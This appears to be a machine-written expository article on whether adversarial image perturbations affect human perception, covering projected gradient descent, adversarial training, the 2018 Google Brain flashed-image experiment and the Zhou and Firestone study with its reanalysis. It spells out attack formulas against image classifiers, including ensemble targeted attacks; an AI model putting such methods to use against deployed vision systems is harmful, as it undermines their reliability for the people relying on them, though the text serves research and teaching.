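# Human perceptual sensitivity to adversarial image perturbations

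## What adversarial perturbations are and how their effect on people is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to change the label that a neural network gives it. To a person, the altered image usually looks unchanged or slightly grainy. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew attention to the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made hardly visible changes to randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled each one an ostrich.

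Researchers did not expect adversarial perturbations to cause such errors in people, and for about five years few of them checked. The experiments that began around 2018 use images from machine learning and methods from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, so understanding their results requires some knowledge of both fields.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier turns one list of numbers into another. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 values. Image files store each value as a whole number, or level, from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale these to run from 0 to 1. The network passes the values through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The last layer produces one score z for each category the network knows (1,000 of them for ImageNet, the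 photo collection most often used for training). A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities add up to 1, and the network's label is the category with the highest one.

Calculus applies to every step of this chain, so a researcher who has the network's weights can compute how much each probability would rise or fall if one pixel value in a photograph went up slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. To make an adversarial perturbation, a researcher keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

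### How projected gradient descent finds a perturbation

The standard method is projected gradient descent. It needs a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives a label a low probability; the usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and ε for the limit on its size. An untargeted perturbation only has to produce an error, so the search looks for the δ within the limit that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. A targeted perturbation has to produce a chosen wrong label t, so the search makes L(x + δ, t) as small as possible. Both searches start from a δ of zero or a random one and repeat a single step many times:

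Untargeted: δₖ₊₁ = Proj( δₖ + η ∇L(x + δₖ, y) )

Targeted: δₖ₊₁ = Proj( δₖ − η ∇L(x + δₖ, t) )

The gradient ∇L is a list of 150,528 slopes, one per pixel value, and η sets the length of the step. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) note in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that only the label and the sign differ between the two cases. Their searches ranged from 200 steps for the smallest perturbations to 2,000 for the largest.

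Proj projects δ back to the size limit, in a way that depends on how size is measured. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If a step carries δ beyond an L2 limit, the projection shrinks all its values by the same factor until the norm equals ε. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and its projection reduces any change larger than ε to ε. Attacks under an L∞ limit commonly use only the sign of each slope, so that every value moves up or down by the same amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of this kind with size ε.

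Goodfellow and colleagues used a weighted sum to explain why such faint changes matter. If the sum has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn, which can be large with 150,000 inputs. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen this contrast with handwritten digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the 0–1 scale left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still got 51% of them right, while computed perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

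This kind of search could miss much stronger perturbations. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues looked for them by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, which is why later work treats projected gradient descent as a serious test of a network.

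### Perturbation sizes on a common scale

Studies report perturbation sizes in different norms and on different pixel scales, so an "ε of 3" in one may be close to an "ε of 2" in another. They can be compared by converting each to the root-mean-square change per pixel value. For a 224 × 224 colour image on the 0–1 scale, this is the L2 norm divided by about 388 (the square root of the number of pixel values, 150,528), then multiplied by 255 to convert it to the 0–255 scale. An L2 norm of 30 is about 20 levels on that scale, and an L2 norm of 3 is about 2. Under an L∞ limit of 2 levels, the root-mean-square change is also at most 2, because no value changes by more than that.

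| Stated size | L2 norm, 0–1 scale | Root-mean-square change, levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ limit of 2 levels | at most 3.0 | at most 2 |
| L2 size of 3 | 3 | about 2 |
| L∞ limit of 4 levels | at most 6.1 | at most 4 |
| L∞ limit of 8 levels | at most 12.2 | at most 8 |
| L∞ limit of 16 levels | at most 24.3 | at most 16 |
| L2 size of 30 | 30 | about 20 |
| L∞ limit of 32 levels | at most 48.7 | at most 32 |
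| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | about 130 | about 85 |

The figure for two unrelated photographs comes from Gaziv and colleagues, who also estimated that people can still recognize objects after *random* changes up to an L2 size of 30. Machine-learning tests mostly use much smaller changes. *RobustBench*, a benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), uses an L∞ limit of 4 levels for ImageNet and 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small images. The original perturbations against AlexNet were even fainter, at about 1.7 levels on average.

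An average does not show how the change is spread across the image. An L2 size of 30 would allow 300 pixels, a patch of roughly 17 by 17, to go from black to white with the rest of the picture unchanged. An L∞ limit of 2 levels rules this out, because no pixel value can change by more than 2 levels. The same L2 size also means a smaller average change in a larger image. An L2 size of 0.5 corresponds to about 2 levels on a CIFAR image of 32 × 32 pixels and a third of a level on a 224 × 224 photograph. Neither norm measures visibility, since a change of the same number of levels can be invisible in foliage but stand out against a clear sky. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, say that no distance measure matches human judgments of similarity perfectly.

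### Fooling images

Some images called "adversarial" did not start as photographs. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) began with random pixels or simple generated patterns, mutated them, and kept whichever variants raised AlexNet's probability for some category. After thousands of rounds, this produced stripes, blobs and grids that AlexNet labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% probability. It also produced some images resembling television static, but these were harder to make and reached 99% for only 45 of the 1,000 categories. Many of these patterns, called fooling images, contain a trace of the category that is visible to someone who knows the label. For example, the "starfish" has orange on watery blue, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white.

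A fooling image has no original, no limit on the size of the perturbation and no correct answer, so someone who agrees that an orange shape on blue looks more like a starfish than a bagel has made no error. A perturbed photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a person who calls it a cat is wrong. Researchers have tested people on both kinds of image, but agreement between people and networks on fooling images is weak evidence of how people respond to perturbed photographs.

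### Transfer and adversarial training

A perturbation computed on one network often causes errors in another. Szegedy and colleagues reported this effect, called transfer, alongside the original discovery of adversarial perturbations. In their digit experiments, perturbations computed on one small network made a second network, of a different size, misclassify 20% of the images, while random noise of greater magnitude caused it no errors. Perturbations computed on the second network made the first misclassify only 7%. Transfer also occurred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. Later work found that a perturbation transfers better if it has to fool several networks at once. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) therefore computed each perturbation on ten networks together.

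Adversarial training is the main way to make a network harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an even mixture of ordinary and perturbed images, and its error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues gave the method its general form:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the worst perturbation for the current weights θ, and the outer part changes the weights to lower the loss under that perturbation, averaged over the training images. In practice, each round of training uses projected gradient descent against the current network to perturb the images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. A network trained this way is called a robust network, and one trained without such a defence is called a standard network.

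Networks described as "robust" still make many errors under attack. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy under their strongest attack in 2017. By 2021 the top entry on the RobustBench list had 66.6% accuracy at 8 levels, compared with 92% on unaltered images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still among the most widely used defences. Researchers who study human vision also use robust networks to compute the perturbations they show people.

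### The assumption that people are immune

The belief that people are immune to adversarial perturbations began as common sense. Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to ignore tiny perturbations because a tiny change does not normally turn one object into another. When networks did not ignore them, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the networks "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared such networks to a Potemkin village because they work on natural images but fail on others. Nguyen and colleagues also presented their fooling images as showing a difference between network vision and human vision.

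The conclusion also mattered to neuroscientists, who were using the same networks as models of the primate visual system. If a change that no person notices can make a network label a lion as a library, the network presumably recognizes lions by something other than what people use. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) makes the narrower claim that adversarial examples reveal a mismatch between networks and brains for certain *local* changes around an image. That leaves open how well the two agree over the wider range of images.

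The inference depends on two claims, that the perturbations fool networks and that they don't affect people. Researchers had measured the networks' errors many times, but they had mostly judged the effect on people by looking at the pictures themselves. Zhou and Firestone (2019) noted in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* how little work had tested the assumption that people would not be affected. The comparison was also uneven, because each network faced a perturbation computed from its own weights, while people saw one computed for a network. A second network also resists many perturbations computed for the first, as the 7% and 20% in the digit experiments show.

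### What counts as a mistake

Some of the confusion came from the definition. Elsayed and colleagues adopt one that counts any input designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example. They reject two common additional requirements, that the change be invisible and that the resulting label differ from human judgment. Either requirement would make adversarial examples for people impossible by definition. A change that alters how a person classifies an image has altered what that person perceives, so it cannot count as imperceptible. The label a person gives is itself the human judgment, so it cannot meet the second requirement.

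A definition based on error, however, needs a correct answer. Some tasks clearly have one. Whether a number is prime, for example, doesn't depend on what a hurried person guesses. The correct answer is less clear for a perturbed photograph, because it no longer records a real scene. Elsayed and colleagues therefore use the working rule that the correct label is the one people gave to the clean photograph, and that a small perturbation doesn't change it. Croce and colleagues build the same assumption into their benchmark, choosing size limits within which the true label should stay the same. The rule is reasonable at 2 or 4 levels, but it is harder to defend when people with time to look also change their answer, a problem that arises with robust networks.

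### Why human results are lower bounds

Projected gradient descent can't be run on a person, because computing the gradient requires a description of every weight and connection, and no such description of a brain exists. Even a crude estimate of the gradient by trial and error would require the person to make at least one judgment per pixel value, or about 150,000 for a single step, each about a change too small to notice, whereas participants in the 2018 experiment completed between 140 and 950 trials each.

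The perturbations in these studies are all generated using a model, so any effect on people is transfer from that model to human vision. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their human results as lower bounds, since a model closer to human vision might produce more effective perturbations of the same size. For a fair comparison, they also tested their perturbations on a surrogate, a network of the same design trained from a different random start. The surrogate is in roughly the same position as a human observer because neither was used to generate the perturbations.

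A weak attack can make a classifier seem more robust than it is. A defence for neural networks called defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed better attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. An experiment that finds no effect on people may likewise have used too weak an attack, and no attack with full access to the brain is available to settle the question. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some human weakness. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it handles images with very many pixel values and makes errors under ordinary noise. The argument does not show that people and networks share the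 same adversarial examples.

The lower bound holds only if the measured effect is genuine. A careless experiment can overstate the effect, for instance by including the degradation that any noise causes in an image.

### Forced choice, masks and flipped controls

People asked to name the animal in a perturbed photograph of a cat nearly always answer "cat", even if the perturbation made the image very slightly more dog-like. Experimenters therefore use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of a fixed set of answers. Over many trials, a slight effect appears as a departure from chance level, the score that random answers would get (50% with two options, 12.5% with eight, 11.1% with nine and about 2% with 48). Chance is the right baseline only if nothing else in the picture favours an answer. When the photograph shows a cat and the options are "cat" and "dog", experimenters have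 to compare the error rate with the rate on clean or control images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, warn against reading too much into above-chance agreement between people and networks. With 48 images and 48 labels, random answers match the network's label about once, so a participant who matches it twice and disagrees 46 times is above chance. Agreement also depends on the other labels offered. One fooling image shows a fluorescent orange curve, which a network labels "volcano". That label is easy to guess when the alternatives are drawn at random, but much less easy when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

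People make so few errors when they have time to look at a photograph that any effect of a perturbation is hard to detect. Experimenters can make the task harder by showing the image briefly and following it with a mask, a meaningless pattern that cuts short the brain's processing of the image. Elsayed and colleagues showed each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. The short exposure also leaves less time for signals from later visual areas to feed back to earlier ones, which should make the brain's processing more like that of the networks, where signals run in only one direction. The drawback is that the result applies to hurried viewing. Gaziv and colleagues showed images for 200 milliseconds without a mask. In most of their experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues set no time limit and showed two altered versions of the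 same photograph side by side, asking, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Both versions contain the same object, so people cannot choose between them by recognizing it.

Noise itself makes pictures harder to recognise, so the usual control is to turn the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. Flipping preserves the perturbation's texture and its size in either norm, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the image. This removes nearly all the effect on networks. In the tests of Elsayed and colleagues, flipped perturbations changed the answers of two separate networks on at most 1.5% of the photographs. If people make more errors with the upright version than with the flipped one, the amount of noise cannot be the reason. Veerabadran and colleagues also used a left–right flip, which is stricter because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble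 each other more than the top and bottom do.

Comparing upright and flipped perturbations doesn't rule out the possibility that the upright one might happen to cover a telling detail, such as the cat's ears, that the flipped one leaves clear. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this by offering only wrong answers. They would perturb a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. Hiding part of an aeroplane favours neither answer, so if people reliably choose "dog" more than 50% of the time, the perturbation pushed their choice in the intended direction.

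Participants also lose concentration and press buttons at random, which moves every score towards chance. Gaziv and colleagues estimated how often each person lapsed, using trials with a plain blue triangle or circle, and corrected the results for it. Veerabadran and colleagues instead excluded people who failed obvious check questions, and they acknowledge that the remaining inattention moves their figures towards 50%. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable, even for perturbations of similar size.

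## Images flashed for a fraction of a second: the 2018 Google Brain experiment

Elsayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, ran the first thorough test of whether adversarial perturbations affect people. They first titled their paper *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018). The published title narrows the claim to "time-limited humans", which fits the experiment better because participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second.

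The researchers had some reason to expect an effect. A perturbation computed on one network usually has no structure that people can recognise, even when magnified. But others had made perturbations that still worked when the picture was rotated or rescaled, and some of these looked like the object the network was meant to see. An image of a cat altered to be classified as a computer took on computer-like features, and a patch designed to make networks classify images as toasters looked a little like a toaster. Perhaps a perturbation that had to work on many networks would also contain features that influence human perception.

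If the brain resisted such perturbations, engineers would have proof that a mechanism of resistance exists and could be copied. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that if it did not, security researchers might do better to build systems that stay safe even when one component is fooled.

### Fooling ten networks at once

The ten networks came from six designs in the Inception and ResNet families, the leading image classifiers of the previous few years. All were trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, many of which mean little to most people, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". The researchers therefore merged some of them into six broad classes in three pairs: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the dog breeds.

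To attack all ten networks together, they combined the probabilities Pₖ that the networks gave to the target class t, using a geometric mean:

P(t | x) ∝ exp( (1/10) Σₖ log Pₖ(t | x) )

They then ran a targeted search under an L∞ limit, in steps of 2 levels per pixel value. If the largest change in the finished perturbation was below the limit, they scaled the perturbation up to reach it. The limit was 32 levels out of 255 in the main part of the experiment and 40 in one condition. To leave room for these changes, they had first rescaled every photograph's pixel values to the range from 40 to 215, which reduced contrast somewhat.

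The limit of 32 levels is eight times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, and participants could see the noise. The researchers wanted a perturbation strong enough that it might influence people but weak enough that anyone with time to look would still name the object correctly.

The researchers kept a perturbed photograph only if it fooled all ten networks, or at least seven of the ten in the 40-level condition. They tested whether the perturbations transferred to two other networks. On the 32-level photographs, a standard ResNet gave the target label to 87% of the cats and dogs, 85% of the spiders and snakes and 57% of the vegetables. An adversarially trained Inception network did no better, at 89%, 87% and 74%.

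Turning the perturbations upside down removed nearly all of this effect. The flipped noise still lowered the two networks' accuracy from 96–100% on clean photographs to 85–95%, but the errors no longer favored the class the attack had targeted.

### The retinal layer

A person sees sharply only in about the central 5° of the visual field, and resolution falls steadily with distance from the centre, whereas a network receives every pixel equally sharp. An attack on a network can therefore rely on fine detail near the edge of the picture that someone looking at the centre cannot resolve.

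To prevent this, Elsayed and colleagues put a blurring step, the retinal layer, in front of each network. For a point at distance c from the centre of a picture that the viewer sees from distance d, the layer computes:

θ = arctan(c / d)

r = min(αθ, β)

Here θ is the angle between the point and the centre of gaze, and r is the smallest separation the eye can resolve at that angle. The constant α sets how fast the blur grows away from the centre, and β sets its maximum. The layer is based on measurements of resolution in macaque monkeys. It converts r into pixels and filters out finer detail. In the experiment the picture was 15.24 cm wide and the viewer sat 61 cm away, so the middle of each edge was about 7° from the centre and the corners about 10°.

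Gradients pass through the blur as they do through any other layer, so the search gains nothing from detail that the blur removes. The researchers trained five of the ten networks with the retinal layer in place and added it to the other five after training.

### What a participant did

The 38 participants came from the researchers' own institute but were not involved in the team's projects. Each sat in a dimly lit room in front of a fast monitor and worked on one class pair per session. A cross appeared for between half a second and a second to fix the participant's gaze. The photograph then appeared for 63 or 71 ms, followed by the masks. The participant had a little over two seconds after the last mask to press one of two buttons.

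The researchers removed photographs with large green lawns from the cat and dog set because almost all of them showed dogs, so participants could sometimes have guessed the answer from colour alone.

An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' paper asked whether people had simply pressed the wrong button, since the assignment of classes to buttons changed at random between sessions. According to the published paper, there were labels beside the buttons and practice trials with long exposures and feedback. Such mistakes would in any case have affected all the conditions about equally, because trials from different conditions were mixed together.

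### Four conditions

Every photograph appeared in one of four conditions. The examples below are for a session on cats and dogs.

| Condition | Example | L∞ size, levels | Rival explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat | None | The brief exposure causes the errors |
| Adversarial | A cat perturbed towards "dog" | 32 | (The effect under test) |
| Flipped | A cat with the same perturbation upside down | 32 | Any noise of this strength causes the errors |
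| False | An aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" or "cat" | 40 | The perturbation hides the object but suggests nothing else |

In the false condition, where both answers are wrong, half of the perturbations targeted one class and half the other. Someone who always pressed "dog" when in doubt would therefore match the target 50% of the time, so a general preference for one answer could not produce a result above chance.

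The false condition had no version with the perturbation flipped. A perturbation aimed at broccoli might contain a bumpy texture that makes people think of broccoli wherever it lands on the picture, and this would count as success in the false condition. The photographs with flipped perturbations rule out this explanation because they contain the same texture, but they don't rule out that the upright perturbation covers something important. Each control rules out the explanation that the other leaves open, but no single comparison showed that people moved towards the chosen class because the perturbation lined up with the picture.

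### Errors and biased choices

In the false condition, participants chose the target class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The bias was strongest for spider and snake, weaker for cat and dog, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage. On average, an aeroplane image perturbed toward "dog" drew more "dog" than "cat" answers.

When the correct answer was available, people made more errors on adversarial photographs than on clean ones. They also made more errors than on flipped ones, with p below 0.001 for the pets and the vegetables and equal to 0.05 for spider and snake. Elsayed and colleagues also counted how many individuals followed the pattern:

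| Class pair | Participants | Less accurate than on clean photographs | Less accurate than on flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider and snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The right-hand column matters more, because only the flipped photographs contain the same amount of noise as the adversarial ones. But its results are less impressive than one would expect from the p-values. If each of 35 people had an even chance of doing better or worse, at least 22 would do worse about 9% of the time. The very small p-values came from averages over all trials, and each participant completed many trials. The counts are in the same direction for all three pairs, but around a third of participants did not show the effect when flipped photographs were the comparison.

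Results also varied widely between pictures, which the averages don't show. All seven people who saw one perturbed dog photograph called it a cat, compared with two of seven for the clean version and one of six for the flipped version. Four of six people called a perturbed spider a snake, compared with one of four for the clean photograph. The researchers picked these pictures as illustrations, and they show what a successful perturbation looks like, but too few people saw each one for the percentages to mean much.

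The researchers inspected such pictures and noticed several recurring kinds of change. Some perturbations broke up an object's outline with ripples across its edges, while others sharpened edges, created new boundaries between textures, or altered texture directly. Many relied on changes to dark regions, where the same change in pixel value is easier to see. These observations were informal, and the team did not test experimentally which kind of change misled people.

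### Response times

In the false condition, people answered fastest for spider and snake, the pair with the strongest bias, and slowest for broccoli and cabbage, the pair with the weakest. Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between response time and bias across the groups (p < 0.01), which they interpret as a sign that people were more confident when the perturbation worked better.

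That correlation is based on only three points, one for each class pair. Three points drawn from two unrelated, normally distributed variables have a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, about 29% of the time. The points in this experiment lay almost exactly on a line, which is why the p-value was low, but the class pairs differ in many ways besides the strength of the attack. For example, people may answer quickly when snakes and spiders are involved.

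A second analysis is more informative because it compares trials within each class pair. The researchers sorted the false trials into thirds by response time. The bias towards the target was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones. This fits the idea that people felt sure of what they had seen, although the researchers did not ask them how confident they were. Slow answers may also include more guesses by people who had missed the picture.

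When the correct answer was available, the pattern reversed, and people took longer over adversarial photographs than over clean or flipped ones, though only two of the comparisons reached significance. The researchers suggest that features of the true class and the target class were competing. There is no such competition when the photograph shows an aeroplane, since neither "cat" nor "dog" describes it.

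### The same data in 2023, and a test without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, reanalysed its data as Experiment 1 in their 2023 paper. The participant numbers are identical, with 38 people in all and 35, 24 and 32 for the three pairs. They state in the data availability note that the experiment was "originally presented in Elsayed et al., 2018". Because the data are the same, the 2023 analysis does not count as a replication.

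The analysis calculates one error rate per person and class pair, giving 91 scores, and compares adversarial with flipped photographs. Overall, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial photographs (95% confidence interval). Analyzing the data by person is more cautious than analyzing it by trial, but 91 scores from 38 people are still not fully independent, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat greater.

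The perturbations that raised human error rates by 4 to 9 percentage points caused the two test networks to misclassify 57% to 89% of the photographs. The effect on people was roughly a tenth as large, even though they saw each picture only briefly.

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that the experiment's perturbations, at 32 levels, were larger than those machine-learning researchers normally use. They also note that a two-way choice between the true class and the target cannot show whether people saw the target or just a poorer example of the true class. The 2018 experiment's false condition was designed to address this problem, but the 2023 account of Experiment 1 leaves it out.

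Their last concern is that such a large perturbation may hide the parts of an object that people need to recognize it. To check, they gave 50 online participants the cat and dog task with no time limit. The participants still got 13.5% of the adversarial photographs wrong, compared with 8.9% of the control photographs. People with unlimited time should recognize the animal if enough of it is visible, so the researchers concede that some of the original effect may come from the perturbation obscuring parts of the animal.

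The result also fits poorly with an earlier account of the experiment. In slides for a September 2018 talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, Elsayed and colleagues said that the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. Their example was the perturbed spider, which none of the 13 respondents to an email survey called a snake when given unlimited viewing time. But the untimed gap for cats and dogs, 4.6 percentage points, falls inside the interval for the timed experiment. The two figures come from different people, in a laboratory and online, and the timed one covers all three class pairs, so they do not prove that exposure time is irrelevant, but they make it doubtful that the effect depended on brief viewing as much as the original team believed.

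However, hidden features cannot explain the false condition, where people still preferred the target. Most plausibly, the perturbations both hid some of the original object's features and weakly suggested another object. This experiment cannot determine how much each effect contributed.

### Ingredients nobody tested separately

The team combined several measures that might make an attack work on people and did not remove them one at a time, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The retinal layer probably mattered little. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) describes the team's later experiments, which found small biases with much fainter perturbations and no time limit. In those experiments, the researchers could not detect a reliably strong increase in bias from adding the layer. But participants sat at home, at unknown distances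 from screens of unknown size, so a blur that assumes a fixed distance had less chance to help than in the laboratory.

The evidence on the number of networks comes from one photograph of a cat, which Elsayed and colleagues perturbed towards "dog" using one, five and then all ten networks. The first version fooled neither of their two test networks, the second fooled one, and the third fooled both, while the cat looked more and more like a dog to the researchers. With all ten networks, they thought it looked somewhat dog-like even at 8 levels. They did not test the three versions on participants, so the link between transfer to other networks and transfer to people remained a plausible guess.

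Exposure time varied only between 63 and 71 ms. One NeurIPS reviewer asked what would happen with more or less time, and another objected that people generally see the world without such a limit. The second reviewer also suspected that the attack worked because cats and dogs look alike in a brief flash. That resemblance cannot explain the difference between adversarial and flipped photographs, since it is the same in both, but it does limit how far the result extends. The two classes in each of the three pairs look roughly alike, and an attack that makes some people answer "dog" for a cat might not make anyone answer "truck".

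Elsayed and colleagues also left open why a perturbation made for networks should affect people. Networks might represent objects much as the brain does, or both might have picked up the same regularities in the world while working differently inside. Because the correct label of an altered photograph can be disputed, they suggested trying the same kind of attack on tasks with provably correct answers, such as mathematics questions put to people and machines.

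## Guessing the machine's label: the 2019 study and its 2020 reanalysis

Zhou and Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, collected images that other researchers had made only to fool networks. They left each image on the screen until the participant responded, and asked participants to guess what label the machine had given it. The Google Brain team, by contrast, had tailored its perturbations to human eyesight and shown the images for about a fifteenth of a second.

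The study tested the assumption behind many comparisons of people and networks that nothing a person can see in adversarial images points to the network's label. Nguyen and colleagues had described fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but had not tested this on people. The 2019 study could not show that people share the networks' weakness, because people who correctly guessed a network's label were not misclassifying the image themselves.

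### Eight experiments with borrowed images

The 1,800 participants worked online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had its own group of 200, except the last, which had 400. Zhou and Firestone told them about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers". Participants saw pictures that had produced such answers and had to guess what the answers were. The researchers called this a machine-theory-of-mind task, after the psychological term for working out what someone else is thinking. They excluded anyone whose median response took less than a second, which suggested that the person was just clicking through.

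Four of the experiments used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet. In the first, people saw each image with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the labels of the other 47 images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time and tended to prefer the random label for only three images.

A random alternative can be easy to rule out. For a round golden blob, colour alone makes "bagel" a better guess than "pinwheel". The second experiment therefore offered AlexNet's first and second choices, which for this blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". The third showed all 48 labels at once. The fourth did the same but left out the story about the machine and just asked "What is this?"

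The other four experiments each used a different kind of image:

- **Television static.** Eight fooling images that looked like coloured static stayed on the screen throughout. In each trial a label appeared, such as "robin", with five photographs of robins, and participants picked the static image that matched it best.
- **Altered digits.** Changes to as many as 14% of the pixels had made LeNet, a digit classifier, misread 100 handwritten digits. People could still read them, so Zhou and Firestone asked which of the other nine digits the machine had reported.
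- **Corner patches.** In 22 photographs, a patch of noise near the edge covered about 2% of the pixels. One such patch made a network label a subway train "milk can". Participants chose between the machine's label and a random one, with example photographs of both.
- **3D objects.** The network Inception V3 had misclassified 106 computer-rendered objects from several angles because of their surface texture. One was an orange that it labelled a power drill. Each participant saw half of the objects, with three views of each, and again chose between two labels.

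### Two ways to count agreement

For most of these experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who matched the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues, at the University of Bristol, used the public data to calculate the mean agreement, the percentage of images on which the average participant chose the machine's label. The two measures look very different:

| Experiment | Images | Participants above chance | Mean agreement | Chance level for mean agreement |
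|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 48 | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 48 | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 48 | 88% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight images to choose from | 8 | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 100 | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
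| Corner patches, two labels | 22 | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects, two labels | 106 (53 each) | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The gap is widest with 48 labels. Nearly 90% of participants were above chance, yet the average participant matched AlexNet on only about five of the 48 images. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched it on half of the images.

To show how little the first measure demands, Dujmović and colleagues imagined participants wearing blindfolds. If a person picks one of 48 labels at random on each of 48 trials, the probability of matching the machine exactly k times is

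P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)ᵏ × (47/48)⁴⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 48. This gives 36.4% for no matches, 37.2% for one match and 26.4% for two or more. One match is exactly the chance level. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, and half of those with exactly one. Among blindfolded participants the measure would therefore come to 26.4% + 18.6%, or 45%.

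In fact, 88% of participants scored above chance, far more than the 45% expected from blind guessing, so they were clearly not guessing blindly. But this measure ignores how far above chance each person scored, and it depends on the length of the test. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching AlexNet on each image, about 98% of people would finish 48 trials above chance. A weak tendency that nearly everyone shares therefore produces both a high share of participants above chance and a low mean.

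Firestone, who reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for eLife, explained this with an analogy in the published peer reviews. Suppose someone claims that a diet is totally ineffective. One can report the dieters' average weight loss, or count how many of them lost any weight. If 95% did, the claim is false, even if most of them lost only a pound. Firestone had wanted to refute the words "totally unrecognizable", and a count is enough to do that. The Bristol group accepted that the count can test whether agreement exceeds chance, and it withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound" from its draft. It objected to wording such as Zhou and Firestone's "surprisingly universal agreement with the machine's choices", which readers can easily take as a statement about how *much* people agreed.

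Some readers did take it that way. European Scientist's *humans can think like computers* reported that 91% of participants "agreed with the machine's first choice" over its second. In fact, 91% agreed with it more than half the time, and the average rate of agreement was 62%.

Dujmović and colleagues' table gives the digits result as 1.44 out of 9 images, or 16%, but Zhou and Firestone used 100 images. Nine is the number of possible answers, so the group probably put the wrong number in that column. The table also lists ten corner-patch images, but the original study had 22. The 16% figure for digits still seems right. If participants had a 16% chance of matching the machine on each of 100 digits, about 89% of them would score above chance (11.1%), which matches the 89% Zhou and Firestone found. With nine digits, the figure would be about 61%.

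The digits also show how counting the participants who scored above chance can make a weak result look stronger. Mean agreement was more than twice the chance level on the static images but less than one and a half times the chance level on the digits. A higher share of participants still scored above chance on the digits, because that test had 100 trials and the static-image test had eight.

### A stricter count

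*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post based on the same public data, counts the participants whose individual scores were significantly above chance. 81% of participants passed this test in the first experiment and 31% in the second. With all 48 labels on the screen, 47% passed.

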